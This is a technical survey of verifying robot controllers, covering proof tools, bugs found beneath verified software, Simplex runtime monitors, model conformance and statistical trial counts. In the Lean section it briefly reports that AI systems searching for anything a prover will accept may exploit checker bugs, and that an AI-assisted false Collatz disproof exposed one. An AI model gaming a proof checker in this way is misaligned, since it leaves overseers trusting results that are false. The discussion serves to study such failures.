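VeriDrone, by Malecha and colleagues, is a Coq library for proving properties of drones. Unlike VeriPhy, which passes results between three provers, it states the physics, the controller and the C code in a single logic, so no hand translation can distort a definition. The team also proved its rules for reasoning about motion instead of assuming them. Several early versions of these rules were unsound, for reasons the team noticed only when trying to complete the proofs.

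In one example, a monitor keeps a quadcopter within a speed limit. It allows an acceleration that the flight software proposes if the speed will stay within the limit until the next check. Otherwise it sets the acceleration to zero. The model accepts a predicted speed exactly at the limit, but the C code accepts only speeds below it. This difference is harmless because the code is stricter than the model. If the code had accepted a speed that the model rejects, that would have been a bug, and a proof about the C code would have exposed it. Such a proof also has to account for floating-point rounding and show that the program never crashes.

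In *Towards Verification of Hybrid Systems in a Foundational Proof Assistant*, Ricketts, Malecha and colleagues ran two such modules on a real quadcopter, one limiting its speed and the other its altitude. VeriDrone was not yet connected to machine code, but its developers still planned to do this with a verified compiler and CertiKOS, a verified layer of system software. Like VeriPhy, VeriDrone assumed the time between checks, and it had so far ignored sensor errors. Malecha and colleagues suggested compiling simple controllers directly into hardware, where it is easier to prove how long a decision takes.

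Bohrer and colleagues point out that VeriPhy verifies the machine code and generates its monitors automatically, but they concede that Coq allows more freedom in the models. For a robot with an unusual requirement, this freedom may matter more than automation.

### Where people found bugs in verified software

Few robots run verified code, so most of the evidence about how it fails comes from other software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs:

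| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because unverified systems of this kind have many. The bugs that were found mostly came from false assumptions about the code's surroundings. One server was written to receive each request in one piece and crashed when a request came in two. Another accepted duplicate messages, so an old value could overwrite a newer one. If the processes on a robot exchanged distance readings in this way, a repeated message could replace the current distance to a wall with the distance from a second ago. A bug in one of the verification tools could make it accept an incorrect program if the operating system interrupted it at the wrong moment.

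Fonseca and colleagues note that the connecting code is usually only a few hundred lines long. Their testing tool mainly tests this code and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. VeriPhy's six external functions are the same kind of code, so they deserve the most thorough testing.

Compilers show a similar pattern. CompCert translates C into machine code, and its developers have proved in Coq that the result matches the source. By 2011, random programs from a tool called Csmith had exposed 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. They also exposed six cases in which CompCert silently produced wrong code. In one, a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a value of 0 or 1 came out false. Robot code uses comparisons like this to decide whether to brake. All six bugs were in the part of CompCert that reads C, which nobody had verified. CompCert's main developer then extended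 the proof to cover more of that part, and about six years of processor time spent testing the new version found no more wrong code.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines each of the other parts that the proof doesn't cover. CompCert's proof ends at a list of abstract instructions. Unverified code then expands some of them and prints the list as text for an ordinary assembler. On four processor families, a wrong test in that code made CompCert copy blocks of memory incorrectly without any warning. Another bug printed the numbers for a combined multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. Programs rarely use that instruction, so the bug went unnoticed for some time.

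### Bugs beneath programs proved correct in Lean

Recent cases come from Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a file compression program called lean-zip and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent tried to break the program with 105 million automatically generated tests.

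The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. But a 156-byte file that declared an extremely large size could crash the archive unpacker, for which nobody had written proofs. The same trick caused a memory error in Lean's *runtime*, the library that every compiled Lean program relies on. The error affected all versions of Lean 4 at the time, and Lean (2026) released a fix in April. A robot controller written and proved in Lean would have contained the same faulty function, even with a correct proof about distances.

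Lean's *kernel*, the small core that accepts or rejects proofs, also had faults. On 22 July, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem. Six days later, Lean (2026) fixed another bug, which also got past the procedure that the developers recommend for suspicious proofs. An independent checker didn't have this second bug, but it had recently had a different one, and a single false proof could exploit both. Using two checkers is therefore safer than using one, but someone who looks for weaknesses in both could still get a false theorem accepted.

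How much a bug in the proof checker matters depends on who writes the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, but think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would exploit one by accident without inspection or testing catching the error. An AI system that searches for anything the prover will accept may be more likely to exploit such a bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, revealed the second bug.

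Even a prover with a correct kernel can accept a false theorem if the user lets it rely on compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The company used both results to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and here the list included one that assumes the compiled calculation is correct. A reader who checked only whether Lean had accepted the proof would have missed that axiom.

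## Can the robot check the proof's assumptions while it runs?

A robot may be able to detect worn brakes as it drives, which a theorem prover cannot do. If the robot commands braking at 1 m/s² but slows at only half that rate, the proof's assumption about braking is false. A runtime monitor makes comparisons like this in every control cycle, and a simple backup controller takes over when a comparison fails.

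### A trusted backup for an untrusted controller

Engineers call this arrangement, which VeriPhy's sandbox also uses, the *Simplex architecture*. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system runs.

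Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose one sorting program is fast but too complex to verify, and another is slow but proved correct. A wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

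A robot can't undo a movement, so the monitor has to check each command before it reaches the motors and let it through only if the safe controller could recover from the resulting state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated new flight software and a secondary controller with control laws from the older 747. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old laws can handle.

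According to Sha, someone must still verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, and that the simple controller runs on time and works despite every fault the designers consider possible.

### What should the monitor compare?

A monitor that checked the safety property, distance > 0, would raise the alarm only when the robot touched the wall. Checking the loop invariant, distance > s²/2b, isn't much better, because once it is false the robot no longer has room to stop. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore derives the monitor from the whole model. VeriPhy used this method to produce its monitors.

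It starts from a formula about two successive readings:

`⟨ctrl; plant⟩ (x = x⁺)`

Here x stands for all the values that the model changes, such as speed and distance, and x⁺ for their values at the next reading. The formula is true if at least one run of a single control cycle leads from the first reading to the second. It contains a differential equation and choices that the model leaves open, so a robot couldn't easily evaluate it while driving. KeYmaera X transforms it in advance into plain arithmetic, with a proof that the arithmetic implies the original formula. The robot then only has to insert numbers. For one ground robot, the transformation took about 23 s and produced a controller monitor with 108 arithmetic and logical operators.

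Deriving the condition by proof helps because the condition is easy to get wrong by hand. The model resets its clock with `t := 0`, but the clock then runs for the whole cycle before the next reading. Someone writing the condition by hand could mistakenly require the clock to show zero at that reading.

If every pair of readings passes, the corresponding runs join end to end into one run of the model. The safety proof covers all such runs, so the robot is safe at the latest reading, provided it started in a permitted state and the readings are correct.

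### Two monitors for the robot and its wall

In practice it is useful to check the controller and the plant separately. Take the wall example again (A = b = 1 m/s², T = 0.05 s), but let the robot choose any acceleration between −b and A when the wall is far enough away. The controller monitor accepts a new command a⁺ if one of these conditions holds:

- a⁺ = −b
- s = 0 and a⁺ = 0
- −b ≤ a⁺ ≤ A and d > s²/2b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Ts)

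The controller must also have reset the clock and left the readings unchanged.

The plant monitor runs one period later. With a as the command that the robot has been carrying out, it accepts the new readings if

s⁺ = s + at⁺ and d⁺ = d − st⁺ − at⁺²/2

with 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T and neither speed negative. The two equations are the solution of the differential equation in the model. No sensor is exact, so suppose the plant monitor tolerates differences of up to 1 cm/s and 2 mm. The table runs both monitors on invented readings.

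| Monitor | Earlier reading | Command or later reading | What the model allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0.80 m, 1.00 m/s | Accelerate at 1 m/s² | Only beyond 0.6025 m | Pass |
| Controller | 0.55 m, 1.00 m/s | Accelerate at 1 m/s² | Only beyond 0.6025 m | Fail, so the robot brakes |
| Plant, after braking | 0.55 m, 1.00 m/s | 0.502 m, 0.953 m/s | About 0.501 m, 0.95 m/s | Pass |
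| Plant, after braking | 0.55 m, 1.00 m/s | 0.501 m, 0.975 m/s | About 0.501 m, 0.95 m/s | Fail |

In the last row the floor is slippery and the robot gets only half its braking. After one period this changes the distance by less than a millimetre, so the problem is detectable only from the speed reading.

A tolerance of 1 cm/s also accepts brakes that deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, so the safety proof has to hold for brakes that weak. With a tolerance of 3 cm/s, the slippery floor would also pass the check.

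The alarm in the last row comes too late to prevent a collision. The robot is already braking as hard as it can, but it needs another 0.95 m to stop and has only 0.50 m, so it hits the wall at 0.67 m/s. If it had briefly tested its brakes 3 m from the wall, the same alarm would have come with plenty of room to stop.

### Following waypoints in a simulator

VeriPhy's corridor robot was slow and drove in a straight line. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applied the same tools to a vehicle that steers and accelerates. A planner gives the vehicle a series of *waypoints*, each with a position, the curvature of the arc that leads there, and lower and upper speed limits. No vehicle follows an arc exactly, so the model widens each arc into a band and each waypoint into a disc of radius ε.

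The safety theorem guarantees that whenever the robot is within ε of its waypoint, its speed is within the limits. Suppose it drives straight at 1 m/s towards a waypoint with an upper limit of 0.5 m/s, and ε is 1 m. If it keeps its speed for another 0.05 s, it travels 0.05 m, and slowing to 0.5 m/s at 1 m/s² takes a further 0.375 m. The limit applies from 1 m before the waypoint, so the monitor lets the robot keep its speed only if the waypoint is at least 1.425 m away. The theorem doesn't cover obstacles, so whoever plans the waypoints has to make sure the path is clear.

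A second theorem covers liveness. If the robot is in a reachable state, is moving and still has the waypoint ahead, some series of permitted accelerations takes it to the waypoint at a permitted speed, so the safety rules never force it to get stuck. The safety proof has 53,883 automatic steps and needed 279 human interventions, while the liveness proof has 225,607 steps and needed 589. Both theorems assume perfect sensing.

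Bohrer and colleagues compiled the monitors with VeriPhy and ran them with ε = 1 m in AirSim, a driving simulator whose vehicle physics is more detailed than the model's. They compared amateur human drivers, three versions of a controller that steers in proportion to its error, and a cruder controller that switches between hard left and hard right.

| Track | Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Controller monitor failed | Plant monitor failed |
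|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | Proportional | 6.3–12.6 | 0.1–0.2% | 8–14% |
| Medium turns | Hard left or right | 4.3 | 0.5% | 37% |
| Medium turns | Human | 9.9 | 1.1% | 41% |
| Tight turns | Proportional | 4.0–4.7 | 1.0–4.7% | 4–11% |
| Tight turns | Hard left or right | 3.8 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.7 | 3.6% | 21% |
| Wide, fast curves | Proportional | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
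| Wide, fast curves | Hard left or right | Did not finish | – | – |
| Wide, fast curves | Human | 28.9 | 0.3% | 48% |

No safety violation occurred on any track, and Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the model's assumptions "hold in practice". That conclusion is fair for a well-tuned controller at low speed, where up to 96% of plant checks passed, but not for the fast track. The proportional controllers failed two in three checks there, so the theorem didn't apply for most of the drive. The lack of violations on that track is a test result that the proof doesn't explain. AirSim also doesn't simulate sensor errors explicitly, so a physical car might well fail more often.

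The high failure rate is also hard to reconcile with the car's average speed of 29.5 m/s (106 km/h). In this design a plant alarm triggers full braking, and a car that braked fully after two thirds of its checks could hardly average that speed. The alarms therefore probably had little effect on how the car drove on that track.

### What still holds after a plant alarm

The guarantee still holds after a controller alarm, because the bad command hasn't reached the motors yet and the fallback can replace it, keeping the robot within the model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves this, along with a similar result for plant alarms that is harder to use. After a plant alarm, the robot stays safe if the fallback takes over when the deviation begins and the robot follows the model from then on. But the monitor detects the deviation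 only at the next reading, after it has happened.

The robot was safe at the last reading that passed, and had room to stop if its brakes worked as assumed. Its safety after that depends on how far the plant departs from the model. A car at 29.5 m/s with T = 0.05 s travels about 1.5 m between readings, which is more than the tolerance in the waypoint study.

If the deviation has a known limit, a *prediction monitor*, also part of ModelPlex, can allow for it. Suppose the robot's real acceleration can differ from the command by up to 0.2 m/s². In the worst case, a robot at 1 m/s that commands full acceleration reaches 1.06 m/s within one period, so it needs 0.613 m to stop instead of 0.6025 m. The monitor allows for the deviation only during the coming period. If the braking that follows is also 0.2 m/s² too weak, the robot needs 0.75 m, so the proof of the fallback has to include the deviation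 too.

The ModelPlex article illustrates the delay with a simulated water tank whose controller runs every 2 s. An unexpected inflow began just after one check and had added a tenth of the tank's capacity by the next. The fallback still prevented an overflow, but only because the inflow was small. A controller monitor alone would have missed the inflow, since the controller was working correctly.

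### How much warning does a real robot need?

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on late alarms. The wheeled robot in the paper has to stay within 1 m of its path, like a delivery robot on a pavement. The fallback steers the robot back with a simple path-following rule instead of braking to a halt. Before the robot drives, the team calculates the positions and headings from which this rule is certain to succeed. Every 50 ms, the monitor predicts where the untrusted controller is taking the robot, and hands over to the fallback if the predicted position and heading fall outside that set.

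The team reversed the untrusted controller's steering to provoke failures. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the analysis, predicting one period ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The team then tested circular paths both on the physical robot and in Gazebo, a simulator that added wheel slip and sensor noise.

| Prediction | Largest deviation in Gazebo | Largest deviation of the robot | Interventions on the robot | Safety violations on the robot |
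|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one period) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

A monitor that worked perfectly under its assumptions let the real robot drift 11 m off course. Having the monitor predict 15 periods ahead fixed this, but the team found that number by experiment and no proof supports it. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and motor delays in the offline analysis, which could replace the experimentally chosen number with a proved margin.

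The monitor also supervised a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. With a 0.6 s prediction, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path in three runs on an urban test track, and the fallback took over about once per run for roughly a second. In the earlier circular tests, the monitor's calculations took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at most, well within a 50 ms period.

### Readings that may be wrong

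The simplest monitors assume that sensor readings are exact. The 2018 paper by Mitsch and Platzer drops this assumption. If a reading can be wrong by up to Δ, their monitor takes two consecutive readings and checks whether at least one pair of possible true values, each within Δ of its reading, would fit the model.

A monitor that compares only the last two readings can miss slow changes. Suppose a parked robot measures the distance to an obstacle that its model treats as fixed, and each reading may be off by 2 cm in either direction. Two readings of a fixed obstacle can differ by 4 cm, so the monitor has to allow that much change between consecutive readings. At twenty readings a second, a trolley could roll towards the robot at 0.8 m/s without the monitor detecting that it moved.

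The monitor can solve this by tracking which distances fit every reading so far. If the first reading is 2.00 m, the true distance lies between 1.98 and 2.02 m. Suppose the trolley approaches at 0.2 m/s and the readings fall by 1 cm each time. The second reading, 1.99 m, allows 1.97 to 2.01 m, so a fixed obstacle would have to be between 1.98 and 2.01 m away. The range keeps shrinking until the sixth reading, 1.95 m, leaves no distance that fits all six. The monitor then raises the alarm, a quarter of a second after the first reading. Comparing each reading only with the one before would never have raised it. The monitor needs to store only the current range, not the old readings.

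These monitors are more complicated. The one for a ground robot with sensor errors has 10,980 operators, partly because the automatic simplification ran out of time. In a simulated water tank with sensor errors, about 6% of the steps that the monitor passed should have raised an alarm.

The theorems still require that no reading is wrong by more than Δ. In the glass door example, the laser measures the wall behind the door. At 1 m/s the reading falls by 5 cm every period, as the model predicts for a robot approaching a wall. The plant monitor therefore detects no violation before the robot hits the glass.

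The controller and the monitor fail together here because they share a sensor. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power, processors and timing among the things that a safety case for Simplex must analyse. An ultrasonic sensor would help detect the door, since glass reflects sound. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception instead of control, and notes that different algorithms or kinds of sensor share fewer failures.

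### Somewhere safe to stop

Braking is a good fallback for a slow robot in a corridor, but it requires working brakes and a place where standing still is safe. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and a delivery robot shouldn't stop on a level crossing. An aircraft can't stop in flight, which is why the backup on the 777 is a complete flight controller. Someone has to show that any fallback will keep the robot safe, whatever state the robot is in when the fallback takes over.

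Frequent alarms are another problem. At twenty checks a second, even the lowest plant failure rate in the waypoint study, 4%, would mean an alarm every 1.3 s on average. A robot that braked each time would be nearly useless, and its owners would be tempted to widen the tolerances or switch the monitor off. Some alarms are also false. Jäger and colleagues' fallback once took over for a single period because the robot had replanned its route, which made the calculated curvature jump.

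The robot can handle controller alarms less abruptly. A neural network often ranks several possible actions, and Prebet and colleagues describe a method that picks the highest-ranked action that passes the monitor. If the network ranks accelerating first but the wall is too close, the robot can take the next-ranked action that the proof allows. This doesn't help with plant alarms, such as one caused by a slippery floor, because a different action won't make the floor less slippery.

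A robot may stay safe without stopping and still fail at its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mainly protects the vehicle from collisions and leaving the road. The paper's framework also checks whether a command leaves the mission achievable, for example whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints with its remaining budget.

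Developers can also run a monitor on recorded drives, where a false alarm has no consequences. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* adapts the waypoint model to the Autoware software and checks recordings of simulated drives against the model's assumptions. The software reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. This check comes too late to stop a car, but developers can use it to find out how large the tolerances in the proof need to be.

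## How can the gap between model and robot be measured?

Recorded drives can also help show that the model in a proof describes the robot. For the robot and its wall, one value to check is the braking deceleration b. Suppose the model allows braking of 0.9 to 1.1 m/s². A robot braking from 1 m/s then travels between 36.3 and 38.8 cm in the first half second. If the robot travels 40 cm in a recorded run, the model is wrong about this robot. Lowering the weakest braking the model allows to 0.8 m/s² makes the run fit, but it also increases the minimum distance from the wall at which the robot may still accelerate towards it, from 0.66 to 0.74 m.

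### What it means for a model to fit

A model *conforms* to a robot if it allows everything the robot does. The survey *Model conformance for cyber-physical systems* (2019) compares several precise definitions of this. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich mostly uses *reachset conformance*. A model's *reachable set* at a given moment contains every position, speed or other output that the model allows at that moment under given commands. The model is reachset conformant if, for all commands and at every moment, this set contains every output the robot could produce.

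Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022), in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*, proved that all safety properties carry over from a model to a robot exactly when the model is reachset conformant, meaning that the robot stays within the model's reachable set. If the robot stays within that set and the model can't reach the wall, the robot can't reach it either. Conversely, staying within the model's reachable set is itself a safety property, which the model satisfies by definition. If every safety property carries over, the robot must satisfy this one too.

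Other kinds of property may not carry over to the real robot. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) ranks reachset conformance as the weakest of three common relations. Suppose a model's robot drifts sideways by a fixed amount of up to 5 cm in each run, while the real robot sways back and forth within those 5 cm. The real robot is always somewhere the model allows, so a proof that the model's robot avoids the wall also holds for the real one, but a proof that it never sways does not.

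### An arm and a car

Adding large enough disturbances makes almost any model cover the recorded data. But if the model allows too many behaviors, nobody can prove anything useful about it, so engineers look for the smallest disturbances that make the model cover every recording.

Liu and Althoff (2018), in *Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots*, were the first to do this for a real robot arm, a six-joint Schunk LWA-4P. They recorded the motor torques during 38 random movements and picked four starting points on each. From every starting point they replayed the same torques 15 times, with no feedback to correct errors, which gave 2,280 runs of up to five seconds. Runs with identical commands still diverged, and joint temperature was one of the main reasons.

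Liu and Althoff then calculated the smallest disturbances that made the model cover all the runs. At the third joint, the model had to allow for torque errors of up to 6.9 Nm to cover both position and speed, but only 1.8 Nm to cover position alone. Someone who only needs to prove that the arm stays clear of a table can therefore use the model with the smaller disturbances.

Roehm and colleagues did the same for a self-driving Volkswagen Passat. The car drove four manoeuvres, such as changing lanes and weaving, five times each at 10 m/s, for about 3 km in total. The best model they found covered all the recordings with a reachable set at most 0.22 m wide and 0.47 m long, which is small enough to show that the car stays in its lane. The measured positions could be off by 5 cm, so a recording counted against the model only if it lay more than 5 cm outside the set. This avoids rejecting a good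 model because of sensor noise, but it can hide real deviations of a few centimetres.

### Why recordings can't prove a model right

A single run outside the reachable set refutes the model, but runs that stay inside cannot prove it correct, because the next one may involve an untested speed, temperature or command. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, therefore says that engineers cannot verify the conformance of a real system and can only check it on samples. They can choose those samples to expose problems. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) defines a distance between the outputs of a model and its implementation, and uses search tools to look for cases where that distance is too large.

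Even a very large data set can fail to reveal an effect that matters under a different controller. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, recorded the Schunk arm for 33 minutes. They treated every 4 ms sample as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 overlapping cases for each joint. They fitted six models that each covered all the data, and used each to try to design a better controller. Four of the models left out the delay of about 4 ms in each direction between the controller and the joints. The controllers designed with these four reacted so strongly to errors that the real arm became unstable. The data had been recorded with a gentler controller, under which the delay hardly mattered.

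Statistics can give a weaker guarantee about new runs. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that a model fitted to n test runs covers a new run with an expected probability of at least

1 − k/(n + 1)

where k is the number of fitted parameters. The old and new runs must be exchangeable, the same condition that conformal prediction requires for perception errors.

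Lützow and colleagues tested a car brake on a test bench, with dry, wet and corroded surfaces at various temperatures. They fitted six disturbance bounds to six runs, and the model also covered two runs they had held back. But with k = 6 bounds and n = 6 runs, the formula gives a guarantee of only 14%. A 99% guarantee with six bounds would take 599 runs. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would take considerably more tests.

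### Putting a number on the simulator's error

Developers often test a controller in simulation because hardware trials are slow and can break things. This helps only if they know how much the simulator's behavior differs from the robot's. Bohrer and colleagues' AirSim trials, for example, compared their model with a more detailed simulation, not with a real car.

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) define the *sim-to-real gap* as the largest possible difference between where the robot is after one simulator step and where the simulator predicts it will be. They cannot measure this difference for every state and command, so they measure it for N random state-command pairs and take the largest value. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new measurement drawn in the same way will not exceed that value with probability at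 least 1 − ε.

They then add a random disturbance of up to this size to every simulated step, and test the controller in hundreds of random obstacle courses. They accept the controller if they can be 95% confident that it succeeds in at least 99% of such runs.

The team tried this on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. The simulator modelled both as simple vehicles that drive forwards and turn.

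| | Wheeled robots | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the gap | 600 | 100 |
| Probability that the gap covers a new step (95% confidence) | 99.5% | 97% |
| Hardware runs with the accepted controller | 40 | 10 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |

No one had tuned the controllers on the hardware, so this is a good result. But the guarantee from simulation doesn't strictly carry over to the robots.

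The bound on the gap covers only one step, while the simulated runs lasted up to 200. If each step stays within the gap with probability 0.995, independently of the others, the probability that all 200 do is 0.37. The simulator also draws each disturbance at random, so they largely cancel out, whereas a real robot may always pull to the left. Suppose the gap is 1 mm per step. Random errors of up to 1 mm left or right typically add up to about 8 mm over 200 steps, but a constant pull of 1 mm adds up to 20 cm. Akella and colleagues claim more in the abstract than in the body of the article, where they say only that a controller that does well in their simulator should likely do well on hardware.

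Another limitation is that the bound holds only for randomly drawn states. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) addresses this by describing a gap that varies with state and command, and bounding it over the entire state space with a stated probability.

### How many trials are enough?

A developer can also skip the simulator and count failures on the robot. If the robot fails each trial independently with probability p, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299, this is 0.0495. A robot that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass all 299 trials less than 5% of the time, which is why passing them shows a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Akella and colleagues use the same formula, with "failure" meaning an error larger than any they had measured.

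| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Half an hour |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 5.7 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes roughly 3/p trials without a failure, so a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. To show a rate below 1%, the developer needs 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one fails. A 1% rate is still high for a robot that stops in front of people a thousand times a day, because it would mean about ten failures a day.

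Published hardware tests are usually much smaller. On their own, Akella and colleagues' 40 and 10 successful runs show only that the failure rates are below about 7% and 26%, respectively. In *DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, several learned controllers failed all 15 real trials of a task, yet the 95% interval for their success rate runs from 0 to 20%. By the same calculation, a robot that completes 15 trials without a crash could still have a crash rate of 20%.

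The trials must also be independent samples of the conditions in which people will use the robot. Suppose a floor is wet one day in ten and the robot hits the wall whenever the floor is wet, so its failure rate is 10%. If the developer runs all 299 trials on one day, there is a 90% chance that the floor is dry and the robot passes them all. The developer should spread the trials over many days, and over the floors, loads and battery levels that the robot will encounter. Akella and colleagues drove the robot to a new random place before each measurement to make the measurements roughly independent.

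### Learned controllers in simulation and on hardware

Developers of *learned policies* (neural networks such as vision-language-action models) mostly rely on success rates, which are cheapest to measure in simulation. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 ran the same policies in simulation and on real robots.

Simulated success rates can be too high or too low. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy's success rate was 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on the real robot. One policy put an object into a bin in nine out of nine simulated attempts but three out of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter and easier to knock away. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. They were also too low in *GSWorld* (2025), where one policy averaged 41% in simulation and 50% on the robot.

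Simulation is better at ranking policies. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between results in simulation and in 752 real attempts to pick things up. But correlation measures only whether two sets of rates rise and fall together, so it would be 1 even if the simulator overstated every rate by 30 points. The correlation also depends on the task and the simulator. In *X2Real* (2026), it fell from 0.96 to 0.74 when the comparison included three precision tasks. For threading a rope, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports 0.24 for an established simulator and 0.83 for a reduced version of the study's own simulator.

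These studies measured success but not safety. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both for three policies, in simulation and on a Franka robot arm. It ran each of 12 combinations of policy, task and conditions 30 times in each setting. The simulated and real rates of completing the task had a correlation of 0.91. For the rate of safety violations, such as knocking something over, the correlation was 0.09, so the simulated rate was practically useless for predicting the real one.

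Part of this may be due to the measurements. With only thirty runs, each rate is uncertain by ten percentage points or more. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a person judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones. Still, the same kinds of accident happened in both settings. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. Simulation therefore seems useful for identifying possible failures, but not for estimating how often they will happen.

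### When the robot or the floor changes

A bound from tests applies only to the robot and conditions that the tests covered. The guarantee in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) holds only for the starting states and the controller that produced the data. A new controller therefore needs new runs, as with the limits on perception errors.

Behavior can vary between runs and between robots even when nobody has changed anything. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) reports that disturbance bounds from a single run of a small model car were too optimistic, so the study combined three runs. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024), a second robot behaved very differently from the first. Adding one test case from the second robot was enough for the model to cover nearly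 all of that robot's measurements, but finding this out required testing the robot.

Wear can make a correct model wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose tests show that a robot brakes at 1.05 m/s² or more, and the proof assumes 1 m/s². If braking weakens by 0.002 m/s² a week, the assumption becomes false after 25 weeks. The plant monitor from the wall example, which tolerates speed differences of 1 cm/s, would not raise an alarm until braking had fallen below 0.8 m/s². A regular brake test could detect the problem much earlier, because a shortfall of 0.2 m/s² changes the speed by 20 cm/s over one second of braking.

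Software updates change a robot's behaviour all at once. Lützow and colleagues doubled one setting of the brake's pressure controller and recorded a new run. The pressure built up faster, and the old model no longer covered it for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 s. They enlarged the disturbance bounds until the model covered the new run too. But one run gives no useful statistical guarantee, and they say that engineers must collect enough new measurements to restore the guarantee. They suggest enlarging the bounds until then by a margin based on engineering judgement.

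Engineers may not have to repeat every test after an update, because Lützow and colleagues also prove that conformant models of separate components combine into a conformant model of the whole system. If an update affects only the pressure controller, the friction model can stay as it is. Engineers who count failures of the whole robot have to repeat all the trials after each update. A team that updates its software every week could repeat the 299 one-minute trials each time, but it could not finish the three weeks of trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.01% before the next update.

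## What changes when an AI writes the program?

An AI system can rewrite a robot's program in minutes, so a team that uses one may update its robots far more often than once a week. A dL proof holds no matter who wrote the program. But AI-written robot code often relies on functions written by others for sensing and motion, and AI systems now also write proofs, specifications and plant models.

### Learning a program instead of a neural network

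Researchers first had learning systems produce programs because neural networks are hard to verify. A *programmatic policy* is a robot's decision rule written as a readable program, such as "brake if the wall is closer than 0.60 m, otherwise accelerate". People call these policies verifiable because a solver can check their cases one at a time. A decision tree with 31 nodes has only 16 leaves, whereas a network of 300 neurons that can each be on or off may have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Proving that the robot is safe still requires equations of motion.

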